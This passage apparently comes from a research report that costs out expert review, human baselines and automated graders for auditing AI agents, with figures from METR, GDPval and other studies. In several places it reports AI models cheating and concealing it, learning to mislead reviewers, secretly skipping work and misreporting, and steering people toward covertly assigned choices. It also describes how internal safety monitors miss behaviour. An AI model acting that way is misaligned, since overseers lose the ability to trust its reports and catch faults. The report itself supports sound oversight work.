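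An expert who doesn't know in advance what that act looks like can only look for it by reading the whole transcript. Even then, a tired reader can miss it, and a transcript doesn't contain everything the agent saw or changed. METR says GPT-5.6 Sol showed a tendency to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour, so an expert shouldn't rely on the model's explanations of its actions. When a claim matters, the expert should check it against the files or websites involved.

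Suppose a developer has 100 high-scoring runs with transcripts of 100,000 tokens, and experts do the following:

- They spend 20 minutes on each result, and 60 look good.
- They spend 30 minutes on the flagged passages in each of those 60 runs, and find cheating in ten.
- They read two random 5,000-token passages from each of the remaining 50 runs.
- They read ten of those 50 transcripts in full.

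This procedure, which includes reading ten transcripts in full, takes about 141 hours and costs $22,000, compared with 521 hours and $80,000 to read all 100. With transcripts of 500,000 tokens, the same procedure takes 350 hours and costs $54,000, and the ten full reads account for three-quarters of the time.

Cutting the full reads would therefore save the most money, but ten is already a small number. If 11 of the 50 remaining runs contained cheating that only a full read could find, the experts would still have about a 6% chance of reading ten clean transcripts. A developer who needs more certainty has to pay for more full reads, or give agents shorter tasks so that each transcript takes less time to read.

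## Timing people on the same tasks

An expert who reads an agent's work can judge whether it is good, but can't always tell how hard the task was or whether anyone could have done it with the files provided. To find out, a developer can pay a skilled person to attempt the same task and time the attempt. Researchers call this a human baseline.

A human baseline sets a standard of success. An agent's score of 0.6 on an optimisation problem means little without the score an experienced engineer reaches in a day. A baseline can also show that a task is possible. When a model fails every attempt, the task itself may be at fault, as OpenAI found with many SWE-bench Verified problems. If one person succeeds under the model's conditions, that largely rules this out. The time a person takes also measures the task's length, which METR needs to calculate time horizons and anyone needs to calculate a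 review ratio.

Timing people on the same tasks is the most expensive kind of expert evidence, because the buyer pays someone to do the whole task instead of just reviewing a model's output, and pays again if that person fails. It is also slow. A contractor who works 7 to 14 hours a week, roughly what Mercor's figures imply, needs three to six weeks for a 40-hour task, so a developer has to collect these human times, or baselines, before a training run starts. A baseline can be reused for every model that attempts the task, whereas a review covers only one output. A $2,000 baseline spread over ten models with six runs each costs about $33 a run.

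### How METR timed its contractors

METR has run the best-documented programme. For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines (timed human attempts) totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours were spent on two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST has software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the 97 in the paper take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has research engineering problems that take about eight hours each. METR's staff did a third set of 66 tasks, which take only seconds, using a web app built for precise timing.

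The HCAST contractors had about five years' experience on average and worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, such as using disallowed AI tools. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. For n successes, that is

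length = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task's length is the geometric mean, four hours, rather than the ordinary average, five. The geometric mean gives less weight to unusually long times, and METR found that it predicted models' success better.

RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours to score as highly as possible. The pass mark is the average score of contractors who worked for seven to nine hours. They could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than people would reach without them.

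Of the paper's 169 tasks, 148 had measured human times. Researchers estimated times for the other 21, all from HCAST, using evidence such as test runs by staff and the lengths of similar tasks. The remaining 76 HCAST tasks had 286 successes, an average of just under four each.

METR also watched 50 of the recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseline times for short tasks therefore depend partly on how clear the instructions were.

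One of the paper's authors said the baselines cost over $150,000, in a reply to the critical essay *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. This excludes the bounties METR paid for new tasks and the cost of the software. METR researcher David Rein guessed in an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the HCAST baselines cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Spending $150,000 on 2,529 hours would work out to $59 an hour. A vendor charging $154 an hour would have billed about $390,000 for the same hours.

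### Paying for failed attempts

Only successful attempts give a time, so the buyer has to spread the cost of the failures over them:

cost per successful baseline = hours per attempt × rate / success rate

Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in approximately 460 HCAST attempts, a rate of 62%. Elsewhere, they report the same 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench combined, which would be 51%. On longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. The table uses the billed rate of $154 an hour and assumes that every attempt, successful or not, lasts as long as the task.

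| Task length | Success rate | Paid hours per success | Cost per success | Cost of three successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 62% | 13 | $2,000 | $5,900 |
| 8 hours | 40% | 20 | $3,100 | $9,200 |
| 40 hours | 62% | 64 | $9,900 | $29,700 |
| 40 hours | 40% | 100 | $15,400 | $46,200 |
| 40 hours | 25% | 160 | $24,600 | $73,900 |

If people who fail give up halfway on average, the cost in the first row falls from $2,000 to about $1,600. The table assumes that software can score the attempts, but for a legal memo, an expert would have to grade the human's work too. Adding one 109-minute review per attempt raises the cost of an eight-hour success from $2,000 to about $2,400.

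Human baselines cost far less to collect for short tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small interactive puzzles, recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate puzzles by 486 members of the public. The attempts took 428 hours, with a median of 7.4 minutes. At $48 an hour, the estimated billed rate for an average AI trainer, these seven attempts per puzzle would cost about $20,500 in total. The same money would buy ten successes on a single eight-hour engineering task. Unsuccessful attempts were also shorter than successful ones, with a median of 5.9 minutes against 8.1, which limited the cost of failures.

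### Long tasks without measured times

METR has few measured human times for tasks at the limit of what current models can do. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

Getting three successful attempts at each of those 26 tasks would cost about $155,000, even if every task took eight hours and 62% of attempts succeeded. METR had said it spent about that much on baselines for the whole original suite. If the tasks averaged 16 hours and 40% of attempts succeeded, the cost would be $480,000.

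New baselines might not have stayed useful for long, either. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said the enlarged suite was nearly saturated and needed even longer tasks. Rein told AXRP that paying people to do tasks lasting weeks or months would get expensive, though at the time he thought creating the tasks was harder and more expensive than timing people on them.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, includes tasks of this length. The model has to rebuild an existing program and match its output without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $154 an hour, one human attempt would cost between $12,000 and $105,000, roughly 50 to 400 times the model's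 cost.

MirrorCode needs a human baseline only to establish how long a task would take a person. The original program already defines success, and the model's near-perfect score shows that the toolkit task is feasible. The top of Epoch AI's range for the task's length is more than eight times the bottom, which is precise enough to say that the task takes weeks, but not to calculate a useful time horizon or review ratio.

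Another option is to fix the time and compare scores, as RE-Bench does. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, at least two per task. The experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a coding agent carried out the work. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip and last up to 120 hours. The 120 hours include time spent waiting for experiments, so they overstate the experts' labour.

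An expert who does badly under this arrangement still produces a score, so the buyer doesn't have to pay for another attempt to get one. But Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours preparing by reading about the field and writing a short literature review. At $154 an hour, this would cost $15,000 to $59,000 for 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human standard at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

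That standard was the best human attempt at each task, which depends on how many people try. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, and the best of six scores 1.27 above. A task attempted by more experts therefore gets a higher standard, even if those experts are no better. An auditor who uses this method should give every task the same number of people.

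METR changed its approach again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. No automatic scorer can make that judgement, so adding such tasks brings back the cost of expert review.

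### Cheaper ways to estimate a task's length

Asking experts how long a task would take costs almost nothing, and a developer can check the answers by timing people on a sample of tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work built with experts from Mercor's marketplace, timed experts on 96 tasks, a fifth of the total. These experts had not written or reviewed the tasks, and doing them from scratch took 1.37 hours on average. The average estimate for those tasks had been 1.70 hours, which was 24% too high. The paper's figure is 33% because it compares the measured time with the estimate for the whole benchmark.

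The exercise would cost about $20,000 at the billed rate, compared with $101,000 to time all 480 tasks once. It also revealed minor problems with the prompt, rubric or other task information in 10% of tasks, which the team fixed before correcting similar problems elsewhere. For an audit, finding these problems may be more useful than the timings.

A developer could multiply the remaining estimates by 1.37/1.70, or 0.81, but shouldn't apply that correction to other kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues found the opposite error on the easiest SWE-bench Verified problems, where annotators had underestimated how long METR's contractors would take. There is even less reason to trust a correction based on tasks of an hour or two when estimating a 40-hour task. The sample should therefore include some of the longest tasks, even though they use most of the budget.

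Researchers can also estimate human times from records of work already done. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of research and document tasks for web agents, used the edit histories of documents that annotators made while building the tasks, and estimated an average of three hours per task. A controlled baseline with one person on each of 110 tasks would have cost $4,950 at $15 an hour, before platform fees, or about $51,000 at $154 an hour. Edit histories are free, but they can miss time spent reading or thinking between edits, and the people who built a task already know what it requires.

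Nobody had timed the work that went into a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so METR used interviews to estimate it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, estimates from two of the most active contributors and from an AI model came to roughly 16 hours of human effort per one-percent improvement. METR valued this at about $2,500, assuming $150 an hour, and stressed that the figure was very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed, so timing only the successful improvements would have missed most of the work.

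The cheapest method is to have a model estimate how long a typical human researcher would take, without timing anyone. The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, did this because he couldn't afford to pay people. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses the predicted times to estimate a time horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 14.5 hours for GPT-5. The predictions may rank the tasks by length reasonably well, but if they exaggerate the length of hard problems, stronger models will appear to have longer horizons than they do. Even a few timed human attempts at the hardest problems would help detect this.

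### Disputes over METR's times

The main complaint is that METR's times are too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, by an HCAST contributor, points out that contractors could abandon tasks, that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours, and that it counted only successful attempts. The essay gives the example of two tasks, one taking people 1 to 10 hours and the other 1 to 100, with every duration equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful attempts average 4.5 hours for both tasks, although the second takes about 50 hours on average.

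The success rates would show the difference, because 78% of people would finish the first task within eight hours and only 7% would finish the second. Medical researchers handle the same kind of problem with survival analysis, which treats someone who stopped after eight hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that.

Suppose ten people try a task. Six finish after five hours on average, and four stop at eight. Using only the successes, the task takes five hours. Now assume that everyone would have finished eventually and had the same chance of finishing in each hour of work. The best estimate of the average time is then the total hours worked divided by the number of successes:

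(6 × 5 + 4 × 8) / 6 = 10.3 hours

The buyer paid for this same number of hours per success, so a developer who keeps full invoices already has the data for the correction.

METR accepts that leaving out failures makes the times too short, especially for long tasks. But Kwa and colleagues say many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of expertise. The bonuses also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more. Treating all those failures as evidence of difficulty would make the times too long. Rein told AXRP that METR would need more attempts per task to use the failures properly.

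The incentives caused some of this. A bonus for speed discourages people from dawdling, but it also makes quitting a hard task more attractive. A developer could instead pay the normal hourly rate for all honest work, add a bonus only for success, and ask everyone who quits to explain why. People might then work more slowly, but the developer could tell whether they quit because they were bored or because they had run out of ideas.

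The contributor trusts METR's estimates even less than its measured times. METR based the length of the contributor's own task mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The contributor says they were both honest, but that other contractors had the same reason to exaggerate.

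But when the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks with estimated times, the trend hardly changed. This may be because models in early 2025 failed most of those tasks whatever their supposed length, so errors in the estimates had little effect on the curve. That result is much less reassuring now that models succeed at many long tasks and 26 of the 31 longest have no measured time.

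METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because its contractors knew much less about each task than a professional doing similar work in their own job. Contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's code. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because discarding failures matters most on long tasks and the lack of context matters most on work that depends on knowing a particular codebase or company. Both times in a review ratio should also come from the same kind of person. If a maintainer takes 30 minutes to review a change that a maintainer could have written in an hour, the ratio is 0.5. Dividing by a contractor's five hours gives 0.1, which makes review look five times faster relative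 to the task than it is.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers. The sample is small, with fewer than four successes per HCAST task on average, and most of the contractors had attended leading universities. But timing random members of the public would be no better, since most of them would never do this work. For a buyer, it matters more whether the contractors resemble the people whose work the AI system might do.

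### What to report about a baseline

A reader can judge a human baseline only if the developer explains who took part and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks them to describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and describe what it used instead.

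Whether the human experts could use AI can change what a comparison means. The experts in RE-Bench had help from AI tools, but in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let theirs use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A model that beats the TasteVal experts may therefore not beat a laboratory's real alternative, which may now be experts who use AI.

For long tasks, a developer should also publish the time limit, the payment rules, and the number and length of failed attempts. The developer should label each task's listed length as measured or estimated.

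## Using models to save expert time

Models can save expert time by doing anything from pointing an expert to a suspicious passage to replacing the expert on most outputs. Leaving more of the judgement to the model saves more money but makes its mistakes harder to notice.

### Rubrics that experts write once

Experts took just over an hour per criterion to write the rubrics for Scale AI's ResearchRubrics. At that rate, a rubric of 25 criteria takes about 28 hours. If the rubric cuts a 109-minute review to an hour, it takes about 35 reviews to save the time spent writing it. An audit can reach that number if it reuses its tasks throughout a training run, but not if it uses new tasks each time.

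*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for web research agents, builds its rubrics into judge agents, which are models that grade many small criteria separately. An evaluator who had never reviewed the judges checked them on 15 sampled tasks. The evaluator first considered whether each rubric required the right things, since a judge can apply a bad rubric perfectly, and then graded the individual criteria by hand.

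Rubrics help least with qualities that are hard to put into words. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, a model judge agreed with human graders most on dimensions with structured criteria and least on presentation and form.

### Pointers to suspect passages

A model can also search a long output for possible faults and leave the verdict to the expert. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a tool in which a "detector" marks passages that may be a problem, and a human auditor decides whether each one is a failure. The detector marks passages because a harmful statement can be a single sentence in an otherwise reasonable reply.

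*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that this kind of help works. When a defendant in a debt case never responds, a court can issue a default judgment, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In the study, reviewers used an assistant that cited passages from the case file. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and they spent over a quarter less time on each requirement, so they made about 40% more correct decisions per hour. But these reviewers had a fixed list of requirements, which an expert judging a research report usually doesn't have.

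*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts. Showing them search results and evidence raised their accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. Showing them the AI's judgement and confidence did not raise it significantly, and neither did a debate between opposing arguments. The paper suggests that such help may improve people's verdicts when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

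Experts can also check evidence quickly if a model finds it for them. In the earlier example of a report with 60 cited claims, finding and reading each source took five minutes. If a model found the passage and the expert could read it in two minutes, checking every claim would take two hours instead of five.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) measured how AI errors affect people who report illegal online content and must pick the law it broke. Some got the AI's answer with an explanation, and others got AI help that set out evidence for them to weigh. When the AI was correct, the first group was right 86.7% of the time and the second 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. AI errors lowered accuracy substantially, but less in the second group. The second group also took about 14% longer, a difference just short of statistical significance.

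Helping people review faster doesn't always make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the steps of an agent that operates a computer. When people were shown the usual long list of steps, they missed small but important errors. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to which verdicts need a second look.

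### Model critiques

Asking a model for a critique leaves more of the judgement to the model, because it claims that something is wrong and explains why. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them, so the team knew what a good review should find. The contractors also tried to choose bugs that a critic model would miss at least once in three attempts.

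Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They took about 50 minutes per example, which would cost $128 at the billed rate of $154 an hour. They caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, and say better human reviewers surely exist.

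Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so if CriticGPT missed a bug, there was probably a good chance that they missed it too.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that training models to win human approval can make human review less accurate. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. An audit would normally allow more time, but an expert who gets two hours for a transcript that takes 26 hours to read is under similar time pressure.

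Researchers have recently tried critiques on much longer outputs. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper written by an agent and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four could also question an audit agent, a model with access to the full record of the research. The assisted reviewers found an average of 3.5 errors each, and the others found 0.25. At $154 an hour, that is $44 per error found with help and $616 without.

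The difference is large, but each group had only four people, and the assisted group also had the research records. Some planted errors may have contradicted only those records, which would have made them almost impossible for the other group to find. Also, 19 of the assisted group's 33 findings matched no planted error. These 19 could be real faults or false alarms, and a developer would have to pay for more expert time to find out which.

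Queen and colleagues also tested the auditor on its own. They took 50 claims from an agent's research, falsified 25, and scored the auditor's attempt to find them by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims it caught. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the report. Another agent kept less organised records, and all three audits of its work missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. Keeping well-organised records may therefore be one of the cheapest ways to speed up review.

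Model help can also make experts agree without making them right. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, saw an AI panel's scores and explanations, and scored the videos again. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Nobody rescored the videos without help, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. When the researchers used reference scores made without AI, the error fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 instead of 0.14.

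The paper treats the rise in agreement as independent evidence that the panel helps experts judge more consistently. But experts who have seen the same scores will tend to agree more even if those scores are wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Anthropic in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. An auditor should have experts judge some outputs without help, so the developer can see how much the model's comments shift their verdicts.

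### Splitting the work between models and experts

Wu and colleagues divided books by length, so each labeller could not keep the whole book in view. Dividing the work by difficulty avoids this problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into formal statements that software can check. Auditor agents make simple corrections and leave the hard questions to an expert. The paper reports that this greatly reduces the expert's work.

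The system also requires human approval at each stage, because an agent left alone may get stuck on one problem or secretly skip work and misreport what it did. Every statement an agent edits must pass the verification check again. A legal memo has no equivalent check, so if a model wrongly classifies a hard question as easy, the expert may never see that question.

### Agent-as-a-Judge

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a full replacement for expert graders in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They used 55 AI-development tasks with a total of 365 requirements, such as saving images at a certain resolution. Three coding agents attempted every task, and three experts judged whether each attempt met each requirement. The first round took the experts 58 hours, and discussing their disagreements to reach a consensus took another 28.5 hours. The automated grader, an agent that could find and read the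 relevant files, did the same job in just under two hours for $30.58. It agreed with the experts' consensus about 90% of the time.

Zhuge and colleagues put the cost of the 86.5 human hours at $1,297.50, assuming that an expert in AI works for $15 an hour. At $154 an hour, the cost would be about $13,300, and using the grader would save 99.8% of it instead of 97.6%.

But neither figure includes the cost of checking the grader. If experts judged a random tenth of the attempts as thoroughly as they judged all of them here, this would cost about $1,330, and the saving would fall to 90%. The grader itself would then cost so little by comparison that the developer's saving would depend almost entirely on how many outputs experts still check.

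Before discussion, pairs of the human judges disagreed on around 10% to 30% of requirements, depending on the pair and the coding agent. A majority vote of the judges' first verdicts would have matched the final consensus 94% to 95% of the time, so skipping the discussion would have saved a third of the hours and changed about one verdict in 18.

The table compares the grader with the experts when the grader could see the agents' files but not the records of how they had worked. A requirement counts as met only if the requirements it depends on were also met.

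| Coding agent | Requirements met, experts' consensus | Requirements met, grader | Grader's agreement with consensus | Average expert's agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 6.6% | 5.7% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 29.0% | 39.9% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 28.7% | 26.5% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

The grader agreed with the consensus about as often as a single expert did. But the experts rated the two best agents, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, almost equal, and the grader put GPT-Pilot 13 percentage points ahead. Giving the grader the records of the agents' work nearly removed this error, but Zhuge and colleagues collected those records by hand and say they would be almost impossible to get in practice.

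A grader that agrees with experts on 90% of requirements can agree with them much less often on whole tasks. Tasks have between six and seven requirements on average, so a grader that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every requirement right on only about half of them. The experts judged that GPT-Pilot had fully solved one of the 55 tasks, and the grader credited it with three.

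The tasks were also small. The coding agents had at most half an hour for each, and the experts spent a combined 31 minutes per attempt, so the study is weak evidence about grading agent runs that last several hours.

### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval that uses GPT-5 to compare a model's deliverable with a human's. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues say it isn't a full substitute for experts. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable because of limitations such as the grader's inability to go online, run software in languages other than Python, or properly process sounds other than speech.

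Two graders can have the same average agreement with experts but make very different mistakes, so the small five-point gap doesn't show that the graders are equally useful. Suppose experts would fail 30 of 100 outputs. One grader catches 15 of those and wrongly fails 15 good outputs, so it agrees with the experts on 70. Another passes everything and also agrees with them on 70. Only the first grader's verdicts could help an auditor find the outputs that experts would fail.

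Experts probably also disagree with one another for more varied reasons, such as taste, so taking a majority verdict removes some of their disagreements, whereas an automated grader may miss the same kind of error every time. OpenAI's grader agreed less with experts when judging OpenAI's own more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. This is a serious weakness for a laboratory that wants to audit its own model.

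In other studies, how well a model agreed with experts depended on the measure. For *RECITE* (2026), a study of rewriting eligibility criteria, ten experts checked an automated judge. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.69, within the experts' range of 0.53 to 0.82 with one another. On the yes-or-no question of whether an answer was acceptable, which an audit often needs to settle, kappa was only 0.29, although that estimate is very uncertain.

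A model judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, but when the experts' own agreement is low, this is weak evidence that the judge can find serious faults. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared research reports written by agents. Its judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs of reports, and the true figure for the judge could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

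### The grader is another proxy

An automated grader used in place of gold labels is a second proxy, and like the proxy reward, its score can stay high while quality falls. Developers can detect this only with gold labels on the trained system's own outputs. Checking the grader before training isn't enough, because training changes the outputs it has to judge. In *BenGER*, a model judge passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on answers written by people, scoring 0.60, but scored 0.00 on answers written by models. The sample of reviewers was very small, but the result suggests that a grader validated on human work may be unreliable for auditing a model.

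It is worth keeping the audit's grader out of training, so that the model is never rewarded for fooling it. But if the grader and the proxy reward come from similar models, they may miss the same flaws. A developer who releases whichever version of the model scores best in audits also selects for outputs that the grader overrates.

A stronger grader would also help, but the system it judges may be improving just as fast, and a developer needs new gold labels to tell which is ahead.

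The best reply is to use the grader to reduce the number of gold labels instead of eliminating them. Suppose it scores thousands of outputs, and experts label a random sample of the same outputs. The developer can see how the two differ on the sample and use that to correct the grader's average. If n gold labels would give the required precision without a grader, the number needed with one is about

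n × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. If the experts and the grader each pass half the outputs, ρ is 2p − 1, where p is their rate of agreement. At 90% agreement, 72 gold labels do the work of 200. At GDPval's 66%, treating its scores as simple pass-or-fail verdicts, it would take 180. With reviews at $280 each, the first grader saves about $36,000 and the second less than $6,000. These savings hold only if ρ comes from the current model's outputs, so the developer needs new labels for each audit.

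The sample also has to include outputs that the grader passed. An expert can quickly check a fault that the grader flagged, but has to find the faults it missed without its help. If experts review 50 randomly chosen outputs that the grader passed and find nothing wrong, as many as 6% of the outputs it passed could still be bad.

Companies appear to be far from doing this. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. OpenAI's reporting implies that its monitors escalated only 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding runs for human review. These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than poor work, but the same reasoning applies. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but it can't show how much the monitors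 missed.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. A developer could test an automated grader the same way, with planted faults, which would cost much less than getting gold labels on real outputs. But this only tests for faults that someone thought of, and training may produce others.

### Tasks that software can check

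A developer needs fewer gold labels when software can check whether part of an output is correct. One of Zhuge and colleagues' tasks was to generate images with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them. A short script can confirm that the files exist and have the right resolution, but someone has to look at the images to see whether the word is readable. Software can also recalculate a spreadsheet or rerun an analysis, leaving the expert to decide whether it was the right analysis.

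Coding tests replace expert labels only for the behaviour they cover, so the maintainers in METR's study still rejected many changes that had passed.

Formal proofs save more expert time, but experts still have to check the formal statement. In the system that *Beyond LLM Judge* describes, experts also choose between conventions for definitions and supply conditions that the original text leaves unstated. If the source contains a misprint, experts, but not the agents, can mark a theorem as verified even though it fails the check.

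## Setting an audit budget against training compute

A developer first decides how precise the audit's result has to be when budgeting for the gold labels that software and automated graders can't replace. That precision determines the number of reviews, which account for most of the cost.

### From a margin of error to a bill

Suppose a developer wants to know how often experts reject outputs that the proxy reward passed. The developer takes a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training, picks passing outputs at random and has one expert review each. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number of reviews is

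n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the share that experts reject. The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so a developer with no idea of the rejection rate should assume 0.5. A margin of five percentage points then takes 384 reviews, and a margin of two points takes about 2,400. If experts reject only 20% of the outputs, 246 reviews are enough for the five-point margin. It hardly matters whether the model produced a hundred thousand outputs or ten million.

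At GDPval's 109 minutes per review and a billed rate of $154 an hour, each review costs $280. The 384 reviews for the wider margin take about 700 hours and cost $107,000. Fifty experts working 20 hours a week would finish them in three and a half working days. The 2,400 reviews for the narrower margin take about 4,360 hours, or 4.4 weeks for the same fifty experts, and cost about $670,000. Auditing 20 checkpoints costs $2.1 million with the wider margin and $13.4 million with the narrower one.

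If the estimate at each checkpoint has a five-point margin of error, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of about seven points, because both estimates contain sampling error. That is too wide to detect a five-point change. Reducing the margin on the difference to five points takes 768 reviews at each checkpoint, or fewer if the developer uses the same tasks both times and the two sets of results are closely correlated.

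The formula also assumes that the reviews are independent, but reviews of attempts at the same task often aren't. A flawed test may pass every bad attempt at one task and none at another. Suppose experts review eight attempts at each of 48 tasks, and verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The 384 reviews give only as much information as about 85 independent ones, so the margin is nearly 11 points. Even if every review after the first on a task takes half as long, the developer would do better to spend the same hours reviewing one attempt at each of 216 different tasks, for a margin of about seven points.

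### What a training run costs

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the final training run for leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The authors expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Their underlying paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), put GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. These figures cover energy and the cost of hardware spread over its useful life.

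Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. It reached this figure in two ways. One multiplies an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The other adds the hardware's loss of value during the run to the cost of electricity. Their agreement is weak evidence for the figure because both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived largely from vague public statements by xAI.

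Later runs may have cost more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. At 2.4-fold a year, it would have grown 18-fold. Growth may have slowed, or the database, which has cost estimates for only some models, may lack the most expensive ones.

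The 20-checkpoint audit costs 0.4% as much as a $490 million training run with the five-point margin, and 2.7% with the two-point margin. If the run cost $1 billion, both shares would fall by about half.

The final run is also only a small part of a laboratory's spending on research and development computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If a $490 million run is a tenth of a laboratory's research computing, the more precise audit costs less than 0.3% of the total. But a laboratory also chooses its training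 methods during the earlier experiments, and it may want gold labels for some of those experiments too.

### What makes the bill grow

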